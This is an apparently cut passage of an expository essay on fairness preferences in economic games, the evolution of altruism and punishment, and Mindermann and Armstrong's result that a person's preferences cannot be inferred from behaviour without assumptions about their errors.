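No values of *a* and *b* can fit Andreoni and Miller's total-maximisers either. A student who gives away all 40 tokens, when each is worth three times as much to the recipient, ends up with nothing while the other person gets 120 points. She could have kept 30 tokens and given away 10, leaving each of them with 30 points. Fehr and Schmidt's function gives her lower utility for every point she falls behind, yet she gave up 30 points and ended up 120 behind.

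### One person in four games

A single threshold in the ultimatum game can't test the function, because we can fit any threshold *s* below half the pot perfectly by setting *a* to *s*/(10 − 2*s*). If a responder refuses anything under £3, for example, her *a* is 0.75. To test the numbers, we have to measure them in one game and use them to predict what the same person does in another.

Blanco and her colleagues did this with 72 students, none of whom studied economics. Each student played four two-person games once, without learning how the earlier ones had turned out, and the experimenters paid them for one game chosen at random. The ultimatum game supplied each student's *a*. To find *b*, the researchers asked students to choose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person, and an equal amount for both. The equal amount ranged from nothing to £20 each. A student who is indifferent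 at £x each has 20 − 20b = x, so

b = 1 − x/20.

The average student switched to the equal amounts at about £11 each, which gives a *b* of 0.45.

In the third game, a prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first and the other responded. If the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate too, for £14 each, or defect, which gave the second £17 and the first £7. Defecting is worth 17 − 10*b* to the second player and cooperating is worth 14, so the second player should cooperate if *b* is at least 0.3. Anyone who prefers £14 each to £20 for themselves and nothing for the other player should therefore repay cooperation.

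The fourth game had a common pool that returned 70p to both players for each pound contributed. If a player expected to contribute less than her partner, each extra pound she put in would lose her 30p and reduce her lead by £1. The condition is therefore the same as before, and anyone with a *b* above 0.3 should match what she expects her partner to contribute.

Fehr and Schmidt's function predicted the behaviour of the group fairly well but often failed for individuals. A student's envy and guilt in the first two games explained little of what he did in the others. The function can still predict the group's behaviour because errors about individuals can cancel out. If 60 per cent of students have enough guilt to cooperate and 60 per cent do cooperate, the predicted total is right even if many of the guilty students defect and others cooperate instead. Blanco and colleagues concluded that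 the function seems to pick up different motives in different games, and that someone with one of these motives doesn't necessarily have the others.

The analysis excluded 11 students whose exact parameters couldn't be calculated because they switched back and forth or had no single lowest acceptable offer. Trying a range of possible values for these students didn't change which results were significant. About a tenth of the remaining 61 chose £20 for themselves and nothing for the other person even when they could have had £20 each. That requires a negative *b*, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out. Each student played each game only once, so carelessness could have hidden some of the connections between games. Andreoni and Miller found much more stable behaviour, but they changed only the prices within one game.

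Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected more broadly that Fehr and Schmidt had presented a flexible function's fit to known results as successful prediction. They used this research as a case study in arguing that experimental economics needed stricter scientific standards. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in their reply, *On Inequity Aversion*. The study by Blanco and colleagues gives some support to each side. The function correctly predicted group behaviour in games that weren't used to estimate its parameters, which is a real success. But if *a* and *b* change when the same person plays a different game, they can't be fixed features of what that person wants.

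Binmore also thought that behavioural economists paid too much attention to beginners and to unusual games like the ultimatum game, where behaviour changes little with experience. He argued that in a much larger number of experiments, practised players end up behaving as if they wanted only money. Contributions fell in Fehr and Gächter's rounds without punishment, which fits his account, but the rounds with punishment fit it less well. Selfish players would never pay to punish someone they would not meet again, and everyone else would soon learn to ignore the threat.

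### The offer that he didn't make

Suppose a proposer has £10 to divide and keeps £8. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, accepting the remaining £2 is worth 2 − 6a to the responder. This value depends only on the two payoffs and a, so the function predicts that she will give the same answer whether the proposer could have offered her £5 or had no other choice.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this by changing the other offers available to the proposer. Responders rejected the same offer more often when the proposer could have made a friendlier one, as Falk and Fischbacher (2006) report in *A theory of reciprocity*. Like Sen's dinner guest, these responders cared about the available options as well as the one they received. Falk and colleagues concluded that no function of the final amounts of money can fully capture this kind of punishment.

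The final amounts still matter. Falk and Fischbacher also describe an experiment in which some first movers chose their own actions and others had theirs set at random. Second movers rewarded and punished random actions much less, but most still did so to some extent. A responder can resent having £2 when someone else has £8, even if nobody is to blame.

Experimenters have also separated the two motives by making punishment useless for reducing inequality. If it costs £1 to take £1, the gap stays the same, and a lone punisher has no reason to pay under Fehr and Schmidt's function. Cooperators still punished free-riders, and even spent more on it, while purely spiteful punishment disappeared. Apparently some punishers wanted to get ahead, or at least be less far behind, and others wanted to hurt someone who deserved it.

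### Adding intentions to the function

Matthew Rabin (1993) proposed a way to include motives like these. He built on psychological game theory, in which a player's utility can depend on what people believe as well as on what they do. In simplified form, the responder maximises

own money + r × (kindness of the other person) × (kindness of her response),

where *r* measures how much she cares about reciprocity. An unkind act has negative kindness. Since two negatives multiply to make a positive, she gains from being unkind to someone who was unkind to her, and from repaying kindness too.

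Measuring kindness is the hard part. Rabin compared what a player gets with a reference point halfway between the least and the most that the other person could have given. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004) extended this to games in which players take turns. If the proposer can offer only £2 or £5 and offers £2, the reference point is £3.50 and his kindness is −1.5.

Falk and Fischbacher started from inequality instead. They took the responder's money minus the proposer's, which is −6 for an 8/2 split, and multiplied it by a number representing intention. The number is 1 if the proposer could have given more without ending up behind. It is lower if he had no better offer to make, or could have made one only by putting himself at a disadvantage. The lowest value differs from person to person and measures how much someone minds inequality that nobody intended. With a lowest value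 of ¼, the two approaches rate the same 8/2 offer as follows:

| What else the proposer could have offered | Kindness by reference point | Kindness by Falk and Fischbacher's method |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −1.5 | −6 |
| 2/8 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Nothing else | 0 | −1.5 |
| 10/0 | +1 | −1.5 |

Refusing costs the responder £2 and the proposer £8, so the kindness of her refusal is −8. When the alternative was 5/5, refusing is worthwhile under the reference-point approach if r × 1.5 × 8 is more than 2, so *r* must be above 1/6. When the alternative was 2/8, *r* only has to be above 1/12, so the approach predicts more refusals. Falk and Fischbacher's method predicts fewer, because few people blame a proposer for declining to take £2 and hand over £8. It also allows refusals when the proposer had no choice, which the reference-point approach rules out.

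The predictions differ enough to test. In one online experiment, almost 500 people played twelve small ultimatum games. Falk and Fischbacher's method predicted well when the proposer had two options but poorly when he had four. The distance from the reference point was a poor guide to refusals. Another weakness of the formula is that doubling the harm doubles the reward for revenge, so if punishment is cheap enough to be worth using, people should use as much of it as they can. In a modified ultimatum game, most people didn't.

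### Beliefs that nobody can see

The table assumes that the proposer expected the responder to accept. If he expected her to refuse, he was trying to leave her with nothing, and the same offer was much less kind. To judge how kind he was, the responder needs a belief about what he expected her to do. An observer sees the offer and the refusal but neither belief.

This gives the observer a lot of freedom. The models even allow a responder to see large offers as mean and refuse them out of spite, while a proposer who expects this makes a large offer to be mean to her. Both can be maximising utility. Researchers usually exclude such cases as implausible, which is sensible, but it means that part of the theory's content comes from their judgement about what people are like.

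One solution is to ask people what they believe. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2010) did this in a prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game, and also asked players what they thought the other player believed. The answers and the behaviour were very consistent with Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, particularly for players who moved second. Another solution is to change only the options. Pelligra (2011) changed what players in a trust game would have received if the first player hadn't trusted the second. This should have made trusting look kinder in some versions than in others, but the second players were equally trustworthy in all of them.

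So a function that includes intentions can still fail a test if the experimenter measures beliefs or controls the alternatives. Andreoni warns in his lecture notes *Preferences for Altruism* that a carefully designed experiment can always contradict most models of fairness. Outside a laboratory, such measurement or control is rarely possible. A man who turns down a low offer for his car may be envious of the buyer's profit, angry at being taken for a fool, or wrong about what the buyer could afford. Only the last explanation makes his refusal a mistake, but all three fit it with suitable values for *a*, *r* and his beliefs, so the refusal alone doesn't contradict any of these models.

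## Do altruism and punishment belong in the utility function or in the decision rule?

A responder who turns down £2 out of £10 may care about fairness, in which case fairness is part of her utility function. Or she may care only about money, and refuse low offers as a rule because people who know this about her offer more. Her utility function then contains only her own money, and the refusal comes from her decision rule, the method she uses to choose what to do given what she wants.

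### A reputation for bad bargains

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea behind the second account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on it in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, explain it with an ultimatum game over €4, in which the proposer can offer only whole euros:

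1. Once the proposer has offered €1, refusing costs the responder €1 and gains her nothing.
2. A proposer who expects her to see it this way offers her €1 at most.
3. If she is certain to refuse anything below €2, and he knows it, he does best to offer €2, because a lower offer leaves him with nothing.
4. Being certain to refuse therefore earns her €2, although no actual refusal would ever pay.

Someone known to punish at a loss gets cheated less, so they benefit from being disposed to punish even though each punishment leaves them worse off. The same argument applies to generosity. Suppose one player can send another €3, which doubles on the way, and the second player can then return some of the €6. A selfish second player would keep it all, so the first player sends nothing. If the second player is certain to return €4, the first sends the money and ends up with €4 instead of €3, while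 the second gets €2 instead of nothing.

Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that a person could commit to a costly act by simply preferring it. A responder who would rather see both players get nothing than accept €1 doesn't need willpower to refuse. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used the example of blushing. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but people can trust someone they know blushes when lying. On this version of the argument, people have a taste for fairness because it is to their own advantage, and that taste is in the utility function.

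The argument also works only if other people can recognise the disposition. Suppose proposers offer €1 to ordinary responders and recognise a committed refuser with probability *p*. She gets €2 when they recognise her and nothing when they don't, so she averages 2*p* and earns more than an ordinary responder if *p* is above a half. But a mimic who gives the same impression and would accept €1 averages 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, which is more than 2*p* unless *p* = 1. Mimics should then spread until proposers stop believing the signs.

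Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that this worry is valid but set it aside, because they think people's behaviour shows that some form of commitment evolved. Setting it aside is reasonable only if nothing else explains the behaviour equally well.

### The hitchhiker who pays

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on LessWrong, puts the disposition to altruism and punishment in the decision rule. It starts from Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert when a being called Omega finds you. Omega predicts perfectly what people will do, and it rescues only those who will give it one cent once they are safe. Back in town, paying brings you no further benefit. Someone who looks only at the consequences of paying would keep the cent, so Omega would have left them in the desert.

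The post calls any situation that lets through only minds of a certain kind a Parfitian filter, and treats natural selection as one. Parents who did too little for their children left fewer descendants, even if they preferred to look after themselves. The author concludes that selection favoured minds that can judge an act to be best even when it can no longer cause any benefit. Such an act feels like something we ought to do.

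The post compares two explanations of why the survivor pays. She may care about Omega's welfare as well as her own, or she may care only about herself but have a decision theory that could get through the filter. The post favours the second explanation because it assumes less. Everyone who leaves the desert must have passed the filter, whereas caring about Omega is an extra assumption. The post gives the same two explanations for parents and for prisoners who won't betray a partner. It doesn't claim that people have no feeling for their children or friends, only that a self-interested being with a good decision theory would act in the same way.

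This argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks. Anyone who pays passes the filter, whether she pays because she hates leaving a debt unpaid or because she has an unusual decision theory. The second explanation therefore also needs an extra assumption about which decision theory the survivor has, and the post doesn't specify one.

The author also cites experiments in which people stick to a moral judgement even after the researcher rules out every bad consequence they mention. The philosopher Joshua Greene saw this as poor reasoning. The author argues instead that people can't point to a future benefit if the act was never meant to cause one. But someone who values loyalty for its own sake would also run out of consequences to mention, so the experiments don't favour either explanation.

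A commenter called Perplexed proposed the reverse, that natural selection gave people a rational or nearly rational decision rule and then fine-tuned their utility functions. In a realistic version of the story, the hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver judges from his body language that he means it. The hitchhiker later pays because breaking a promise would bother him more than losing the money. Parents look after their children because their utility functions include their children's welfare. Perplexed thought standard economics could handle all of this and experiments on revealed preference could measure it.

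Perplexed's version is easier to test, but it relies on a promise, and in the post the hitchhiker and Omega never speak. We could add a dislike of leaving rescuers unpaid, and then another dislike to handle the next puzzle, but each addition makes the utility function more like the table that gave the shopper a point for whatever he did.

### Is it rational to keep to the rule?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier gave the fullest defence of the view that selfish people can rationally follow a cooperative rule. His constrained maximiser wants only to satisfy her own preferences, whatever they are. But when she deals with people of the same kind, she does her part in a joint plan close to the one they would have bargained for, even if she could gain by cheating. Gauthier argued that it is rational to have this disposition because people who can tell what others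 are like will cooperate only with those who have it. He concluded that acting on it is rational too.

The main objection is to that last step. Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though the things it makes him do are irrational. If a useful disposition can produce irrational acts, Gauthier needs another reason to think that keeping the bargain is rational when cheating would benefit someone more. He also asks people to keep an agreement they would have made in an imaginary negotiation, and it isn't clear why that should bind someone who cares only about her own interests.

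This objection matters less for describing people, because someone may return the €4 to follow a rule whether or not anyone can show that the rule is rational.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has asked whether moral principles such as honesty are intrinsic preferences, held for their own sake, or strategies for getting other things. In favour of preferences, he notes that people care about honesty for itself, probably because this was the most reliable way for cooperation to evolve. Most people would also still want love to exist if it stopped being useful. In favour of strategies, he notes that someone who values cooperation and also has selfish reasons to cooperate may be counting the same thing twice. Honesty also seems the wrong kind of thing to maximise, since hardly anyone wants the universe to contain as much of it as possible. Ngo's compromise is to care intrinsically about other people's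 welfare and their ability to pursue their goals, and to treat principles of cooperation mostly as strategies.

A utility function that adds up all the honesty in the world fits many honest people poorly, because it would recommend telling a lie to prevent more lies by others. The function could instead count only the person's own lies, but it would still recommend telling one lie today to avoid telling five next week, and many honest people would refuse. To fit them, the function has to give special weight to the lie they are about to tell, which is very close to writing the rule "don't lie" into it.

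### Selecting what people want

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study where such preferences come from. In their approach, people choose what they prefer, their choices determine their material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences spread. A taste for refusing low offers can spread because it earns more euros, even though the people who have it aren't trying to earn more. As with Frank's blushers, this works best when others can tell who has the taste.

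Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) asked what happens when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, but people tend to meet others like themselves. They found that selection favours a type they called *homo moralis*, whose utility function is

U = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff she gets from doing *x* when the other person does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what she would get if the other person also did *x*. The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about this imaginary case. A selfish person has a κ of 0, and someone with a κ of 1 always does what would be best if everyone did it. Selection favours a κ equal to the probability that someone with a rare trait meets another person who has it.

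Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If *homo moralis* expects the other player to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. She should cooperate if κ is above a half.

This has the form of a utility function, but its second term describes what would happen if the other player copied her, not what actually happens. That makes the term close to a moral rule. So whether a principle belongs in the utility function or the decision rule depends partly on which outcomes the function can include. If it can include hypothetical outcomes, the rule fits inside it.

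Evolutionary economists have also asked why people care about anything except having children. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) answer that ancestral history provides different information from an individual's own experience. Over many generations, fatty food reliably helped people to survive, which one person would find hard to discover for herself. But her own information about where food is today is better than anything she could inherit. They show that a utility function can encode the inherited lesson while she supplies the local knowledge.

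In one of their examples, fitness falls with the square of the distance between the chosen amount *x* and an ideal amount that nobody knows. Suppose ancestral experience points to 10, the person's own evidence points to 4, and ancestral experience is three times as precise. The best choice is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5. If she cared only about fitness and had only her own evidence, she would choose 4. She chooses 8.5 if her utility is

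fitness − 3(x − 10)².

A direct liking for amounts near 10 makes up for the knowledge she lacks. Rayo and Robson also consider a function that picks out the best act in every situation, like the shopper's table. They reject it as unrealistic because it would turn her into an automaton with an immense list of instructions.

If sharing food with neighbours improved fitness as reliably as eating fat did, a taste for generosity could have evolved as the taste for fat did. This would support Perplexed's view that selection adjusted what people want. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, add that selection can't hard-wire the acts themselves, because which acts are useful changes too quickly, from clearing fields to learning a programming language.

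They also give a reason to expect more than one utility function per person. They assume that pleasure has upper and lower limits, and that people confuse options with nearly equal utilities. A person can then tell her options apart more easily if utility rises steeply around the outcomes she is likely to face, and if this steep part moves once she has made a choice. So the utility that guides a decision can differ from the utility she later experiences. For example, people expect to be much happier in California, but Californians are no happier than anyone else. If revenge works like this too, the punisher may get less satisfaction than she expected, and an observer would have to decide which of her two functions to use.

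### Never sure that it is the last time

Generosity to strangers may also come from uncertainty about whether we will meet them again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) simulated 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma, some for one round and others for many. Before choosing, each agent got an unreliable clue about whether its game would last one round or many. It then either defected throughout or played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move.

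Mistaking a repeated interaction for a single one loses an agent much more than the reverse mistake. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. In a single round, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. Over ten rounds, cooperating earns 20, while defecting throughout earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If *q* is the chance of ten rounds rather than one, cooperating is better when 17*q* is more than 1 − *q*, or *q* is above 1 in 18. An agent should therefore cooperate even if it is 94 per cent sure that it will never meet its partner again.

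Delton and colleagues ran the simulation in two ways. In one, agents formed the most accurate beliefs possible, and selection could change how often they cooperated after concluding that the game was a single round. In the other, agents always defected after reaching this conclusion, but selection could change how much evidence they needed to reach it. Agents evolved to cooperate in single rounds in both. The second kind of agent cooperates because it is slow to believe that a meeting is the last, not because it has a taste for cooperating or an unusual decision rule. Generosity could therefore come from an agent's beliefs, as well as from its utility function or decision rule. Krasnow and Delton (2016) report in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* that one-round cooperation evolved under the vast majority of conditions they tried, and that it failed mostly where cooperation in repeated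 games failed too.

But the agents had few strategies to choose from. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that an agent could defect in the first round and start cooperating only if the partner turns up again. In the example, this earns 3, then −1 while the partner retaliates, then 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds. The total is 18, nearly as much as the 20 from cooperating throughout, so cooperating from the start is worthwhile only if *q* is above 1 in 3. With a partner who overlooks the first defection, the agent would earn 21 and should never cooperate in the first round. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) likewise attributes the result to how unforgiving tit-for-tat is. Delton and colleagues also tested an even less forgiving partner, who stops cooperating for good after one defection, but this doesn't answer an objection about forgiving partners.

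In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, Zefferman recreated the model used by Delton and colleagues and rejected their conclusion. Delton and Krasnow replied that he had independently replicated it.

### Where the explanations come apart

The woman who pays £1 to take £3 from a cheat may value fairness, so that seeing him lose the money is worth £2 to her. Or she may care only about money and calculate that a reputation for punishing will save her 50p in each of six later games. Or she may care only about money but follow a rule of punishing cheats, because people can tell from her manner that she has this rule and so rarely cheat her. On all three accounts, she pays the £1 as long as others are watching.

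| What she learns | Values fairness | Works out what pays each time | Keeps a rule that pays to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other players will hear about it | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| The game is anonymous and final, but he saw her manner before he cheated | Punishes | Keeps her £1 | Punishes |
| The game is anonymous and final, and he knew nothing about her | Punishes | Keeps her £1 | Keeps her £1 |
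| She now controls all the money, and nobody can refuse or retaliate | Shares it | Takes it | Takes it |

In the second case, the rule-follower still punishes because her manner deters people only if she really would punish them. In the third, her rule couldn't have deterred him. The last case also shows another problem with Gauthier's theory. A constrained maximiser has no reason to restrain herself towards people who can neither help nor harm her, so enough power would release her from morality altogether.

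The table assumes that she adjusts her rule whenever it stops being useful. But she may keep following a rule that she learned as a child, or inherited, even after that point. The rule then predicts the same acts as a taste for fairness, and we can't tell them apart from behaviour alone.

The experimental evidence counts most clearly against constant calculation. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr found that people often paid for punishment that the target would never discover. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that people adjust their behaviour quite accurately to the chance of playing again, so slowness to recognise a final meeting doesn't explain generosity well either. This is evidence against models in which agents have biased beliefs, but not against models in which agents believe the game is a single round and cooperate anyway.

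Other findings are consistent with either a taste or a rule. Responders refuse low offers less often when a computer generates them. This may be because people get angry only with someone who meant to treat them badly, or because trying to deter a computer is pointless. Krasnow and Delton report that people are more likely to punish when they expect the offender to harm them next, when punishing would build a reputation, or when they intend to cooperate with the offender later. This suggests that self-interest shaped the disposition to punish, but not that punishers are thinking about their own interests. Krasnow and Delton compare this to sexual attraction, which evolved because it led to children, though men are still attracted to women who use contraception.

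Gifts are better evidence of a preference than punishment is, because the recipient in a dictator game makes no decision that a commitment by the giver could influence. Andreoni and Miller's students still gave money away, though the smaller gifts under stricter anonymity suggest that some of this generosity depended on who might be watching.

The gap between ultimatum offers and dictators' gifts is also a small test of how people use power. Dictators, who needn't fear refusal, give less on average, as we would expect if people were fair partly for strategic reasons. Many dictators still give something, although they don't have to.

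## Why can't behaviour alone show which part is error?

Suppose an observer knew what a woman would do in every possible situation, whether she was tired or rested, watched or unwatched. He still couldn't work out what she wants without assuming something about how she goes wrong, as Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

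### One equation, two unknowns

Mindermann and Armstrong write the woman's policy as π and her reward function as R, with every reward between −1 and 1. A planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so all her skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if

p(R) = π,

and any compatible pair is a decomposition of the policy. Her situation may include everything that has happened so far, so the definition also covers people who bear grudges.

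A planner has to specify what she would do with any reward function, including all the ones she doesn't have. The observer sees its output for only one reward function, and he doesn't know which one that is. This leads to the first theorem:

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so p(R) = π. The shopper's purchase therefore fits a man who wants the cheapest kettle, a man who wants the most expensive one and a man who hates kettles.

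The theorem doesn't depend on a planner that ignores what people want, so it still holds if such a planner seems like a cheat. Another planner could pursue every reward function perfectly except R, for which it returns π. It describes someone who would be flawless at getting anything except what he actually wants. He also seems strange, but that judgement comes from our beliefs about people, and nothing in his behaviour contradicts the description.

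Assigning probabilities to planners doesn't help unless the observer considers some more likely than others. Suppose there are four possible policies and he treats all planners as equally likely. Whatever the reward function R is, a quarter of the planners turn it into the policy he observed. That policy is therefore equally probable under every reward function, so observing it shouldn't change his beliefs about R.

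### How badly a helper can do

This matters most when a machine acts on its guess about R. The machine's regret is the highest total reward it could get, measured by R, minus the total it actually gets.

Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and four colleagues published in 2017. Whatever policy m the machine follows,

the largest regret m can have, over all R ≥ ½ × (the largest regret any policy can have, over all R).

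We can prove this by comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. Let D be the largest regret that any policy can have under R, and let w be a policy with that regret. If the machine's regret under R is x, it does better than w by D − x. Under −R this reverses, and w does better than the machine by D − x, so the machine's regret is at least D − x. Since x and D − x add up to D, the machine's regret must be at least D/2 under one of the two reward functions.

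For example, suppose a machine decides whether to serve a woman dessert on two nights. Each night it scores 1 if it does what she wants and −1 if it doesn't. If it serves dessert both times and she wanted none, it scores −2 when it could have scored 2, so its regret is 4. If it serves dessert on only one night, it scores 0 and its regret is 2 whether she wanted dessert on both nights or neither, and no plan can guarantee a lower regret.

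Mindermann and Armstrong call the potential regret near-maximal in their introduction, but this bound guarantees only half the maximum. The bound also describes the worst case over all reward functions, including odd ones, and doesn't show how likely that case is.

### Resolving to skip dessert

A woman resolves at noon to skip dessert. That evening a waiter brings the trolley, and she eats a slice of cake. Most people would say she wanted to skip dessert and gave in.

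Mindermann and Armstrong construct three other decompositions, which they call degenerate because they can be built the same way for any policy. The first combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second pairs a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, as in the shopper's table. The third reverses the signs in the second, so its planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and whatever she does has a reward of −1.

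The third works because of a general rule. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), since the two minus signs cancel out. The same rule gives the ordinary story about weak will a mirror image of its own:

| Planner | Reward for resolving, or not | Reward for eating, or skipping | What she wants | Her mistakes |
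|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nothing | None |
| Always takes the highest reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | To resolve to skip dessert, then eat it | None |
| Always takes the lowest reward | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | To make no resolution, then skip dessert | Both acts |
| Takes the highest at noon and the lowest at the table | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | To resolve to skip dessert, then skip it | Eating the cake |
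| Takes the lowest at noon and the highest at the table | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | To make no resolution, then eat dessert | Making the resolution |

All five rows produce the same behaviour. The first three are absurd, but two of her friends might seriously disagree about the last two. One might think the cake was a lapse, while the other might think she has always loved cake and her mistake was going on a diet because of a magazine.

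Asking her doesn't settle it, because her answer is also part of her policy. If she says the next morning that she regrets the cake, she gets a point in the second row for saying so. The friend who blames the magazine can blame it for the regret too.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They usually choose a simple one, following Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong spend most of their paper explaining why the same solution fails for identifying error in behaviour.

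One measure of an object's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The usual way to turn this into probabilities is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit its program needs, so an explanation that needs 20 extra bits is about a million times less likely.

The argument starts from any compatible pair (p, R), including the sensible one, and builds the degenerate pairs from it:

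1. A short program applies p to R, which gives π.
2. Another short program turns π into the planner that ignores its input and returns π. Adding a reward of zero everywhere completes the first degenerate pair.
3. A third turns π into a reward function by running π and giving 1 to the action that matches and 0 to the rest. Adding the greedy planner, which needs only a loop that finds the largest number, completes the second pair.
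4. Two minus signs turn the second pair into the third.

Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few steps longer than any compatible pair. If the shortest compatible pair takes 100,000 bits and those steps add at most 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 100,200 bits.

Mindermann and Armstrong also prove that any pair (p, R) and its mirror image (−p, −R) have nearly the same complexity, because a program can turn either into the other by adding two minus signs. So a preference for simplicity can't reliably separate what someone wants from its exact opposite. A small difference in length can still make a large difference in probability, since ten extra bits make a pair about a thousand times less likely. But which pair gets the extra bits may depend on whether the programming language has a shorter word for "largest" or for "smallest".

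### The part that is still a conjecture

These results put the degenerate pairs close to the minimum length, but they don't show that the sensible pair is much longer. If it is also close to the minimum, an observer using Occam's razor still has the right answer among the candidates. Mindermann and Armstrong's conclusion that the razor favours the wrong answers depends on the sensible pair being much more complex, which they present as a conjecture. They can't prove it because they require a sensible pair to match human judgements about rationality but have no formal definition of one, and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

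They give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that human error is very detailed. In experiments by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A decomposition has to specify the size of this effect for each person and product. But the policy already contains much of this detail, and every decomposition has to reproduce the policy. So only detail beyond what the policy contains can make the sensible pair longer than its rivals.

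The second argument is better because it concerns this extra information. Even an observer who knows the whole policy must make many further judgements before calling part of it a mistake, and people differ in how they make these judgements. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles where common answers break the independence condition. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

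This disagreement shows that there are several sensible decompositions, but the conjecture requires each of them to take a long description. Picking one out of eight takes only three bits, while picking one by answering 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake takes 1,000 bits. That many questions seems plausible because human error is so untidy, but nobody has counted them.

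The third argument is that people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that this is only an indication.

NeurIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, published referee reports on a draft of the paper, which include a similar criticism. One referee at first thought the key assumption about complexity was unjustified, then found the authors' reply convincing and raised the score. The same referee still thought that the first part of the paper added little to the theorem by Everitt and his colleagues, and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution. Another referee complained that the paper contained no experiments with people, and said that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. Mindermann and Armstrong agree that current methods do well on many well-specified problems, but claim that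 without further assumptions, such methods can't identify what people want, however powerful they become.

### Changing the language or the measure

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that their result would fail in that language, but reply that it holds in any language that can express the four steps briefly, as ordinary programming languages can. This is a good reply, because the designer would have to know the sensible pair already to give it a symbol. But it leaves the number of extra bits vague, and the referee who questioned the complexity assumption had asked for an upper limit.

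Another suggestion is to count running time as well as length. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner has to run the woman's whole policy once for every action it evaluates. In an appendix to the longer version of the paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Mindermann and Armstrong avoid this with a planner that can read the reward function's program. It detects that the program contains a policy, runs the policy once and outputs the result.

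Some critics suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, each of which puts almost all the complexity into either the planner or the reward function. But someone could use the first pair in some situations and the second in others, dividing the complexity in any proportion.

Armstrong gave an informal version of the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. In a note introducing it, Rohin Shah warned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method that machine learning researchers use to favour simple models, though he thought the proof suggested that those methods would fail too.

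### Looking inside the head

Armstrong's post supposes that the observer also knows the person's brain wiring, which allows for the possible objection that scientists can study brains as well as behaviour. In his example, the observer knows a machine's whole program, which is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again.

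The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as forced brain surgery would. Or it may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. It may also be perfectly rational throughout, and the switch changes what it enjoys. The program is consistent with all three interpretations. Advertising raises the same question, because a system that observes people buying a product after a manipulative advert may infer that they really like it.

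A reader objected that biology could settle the matter for a living creature, because if pressing the switch makes the creature worse at surviving and reproducing, the switch has damaged it. This is often a sensible way to recognise an injury, but it assumes that whatever reduces a creature's fitness also frustrates what it wants. People who use contraception are a counterexample, because they choose to limit their own reproduction.

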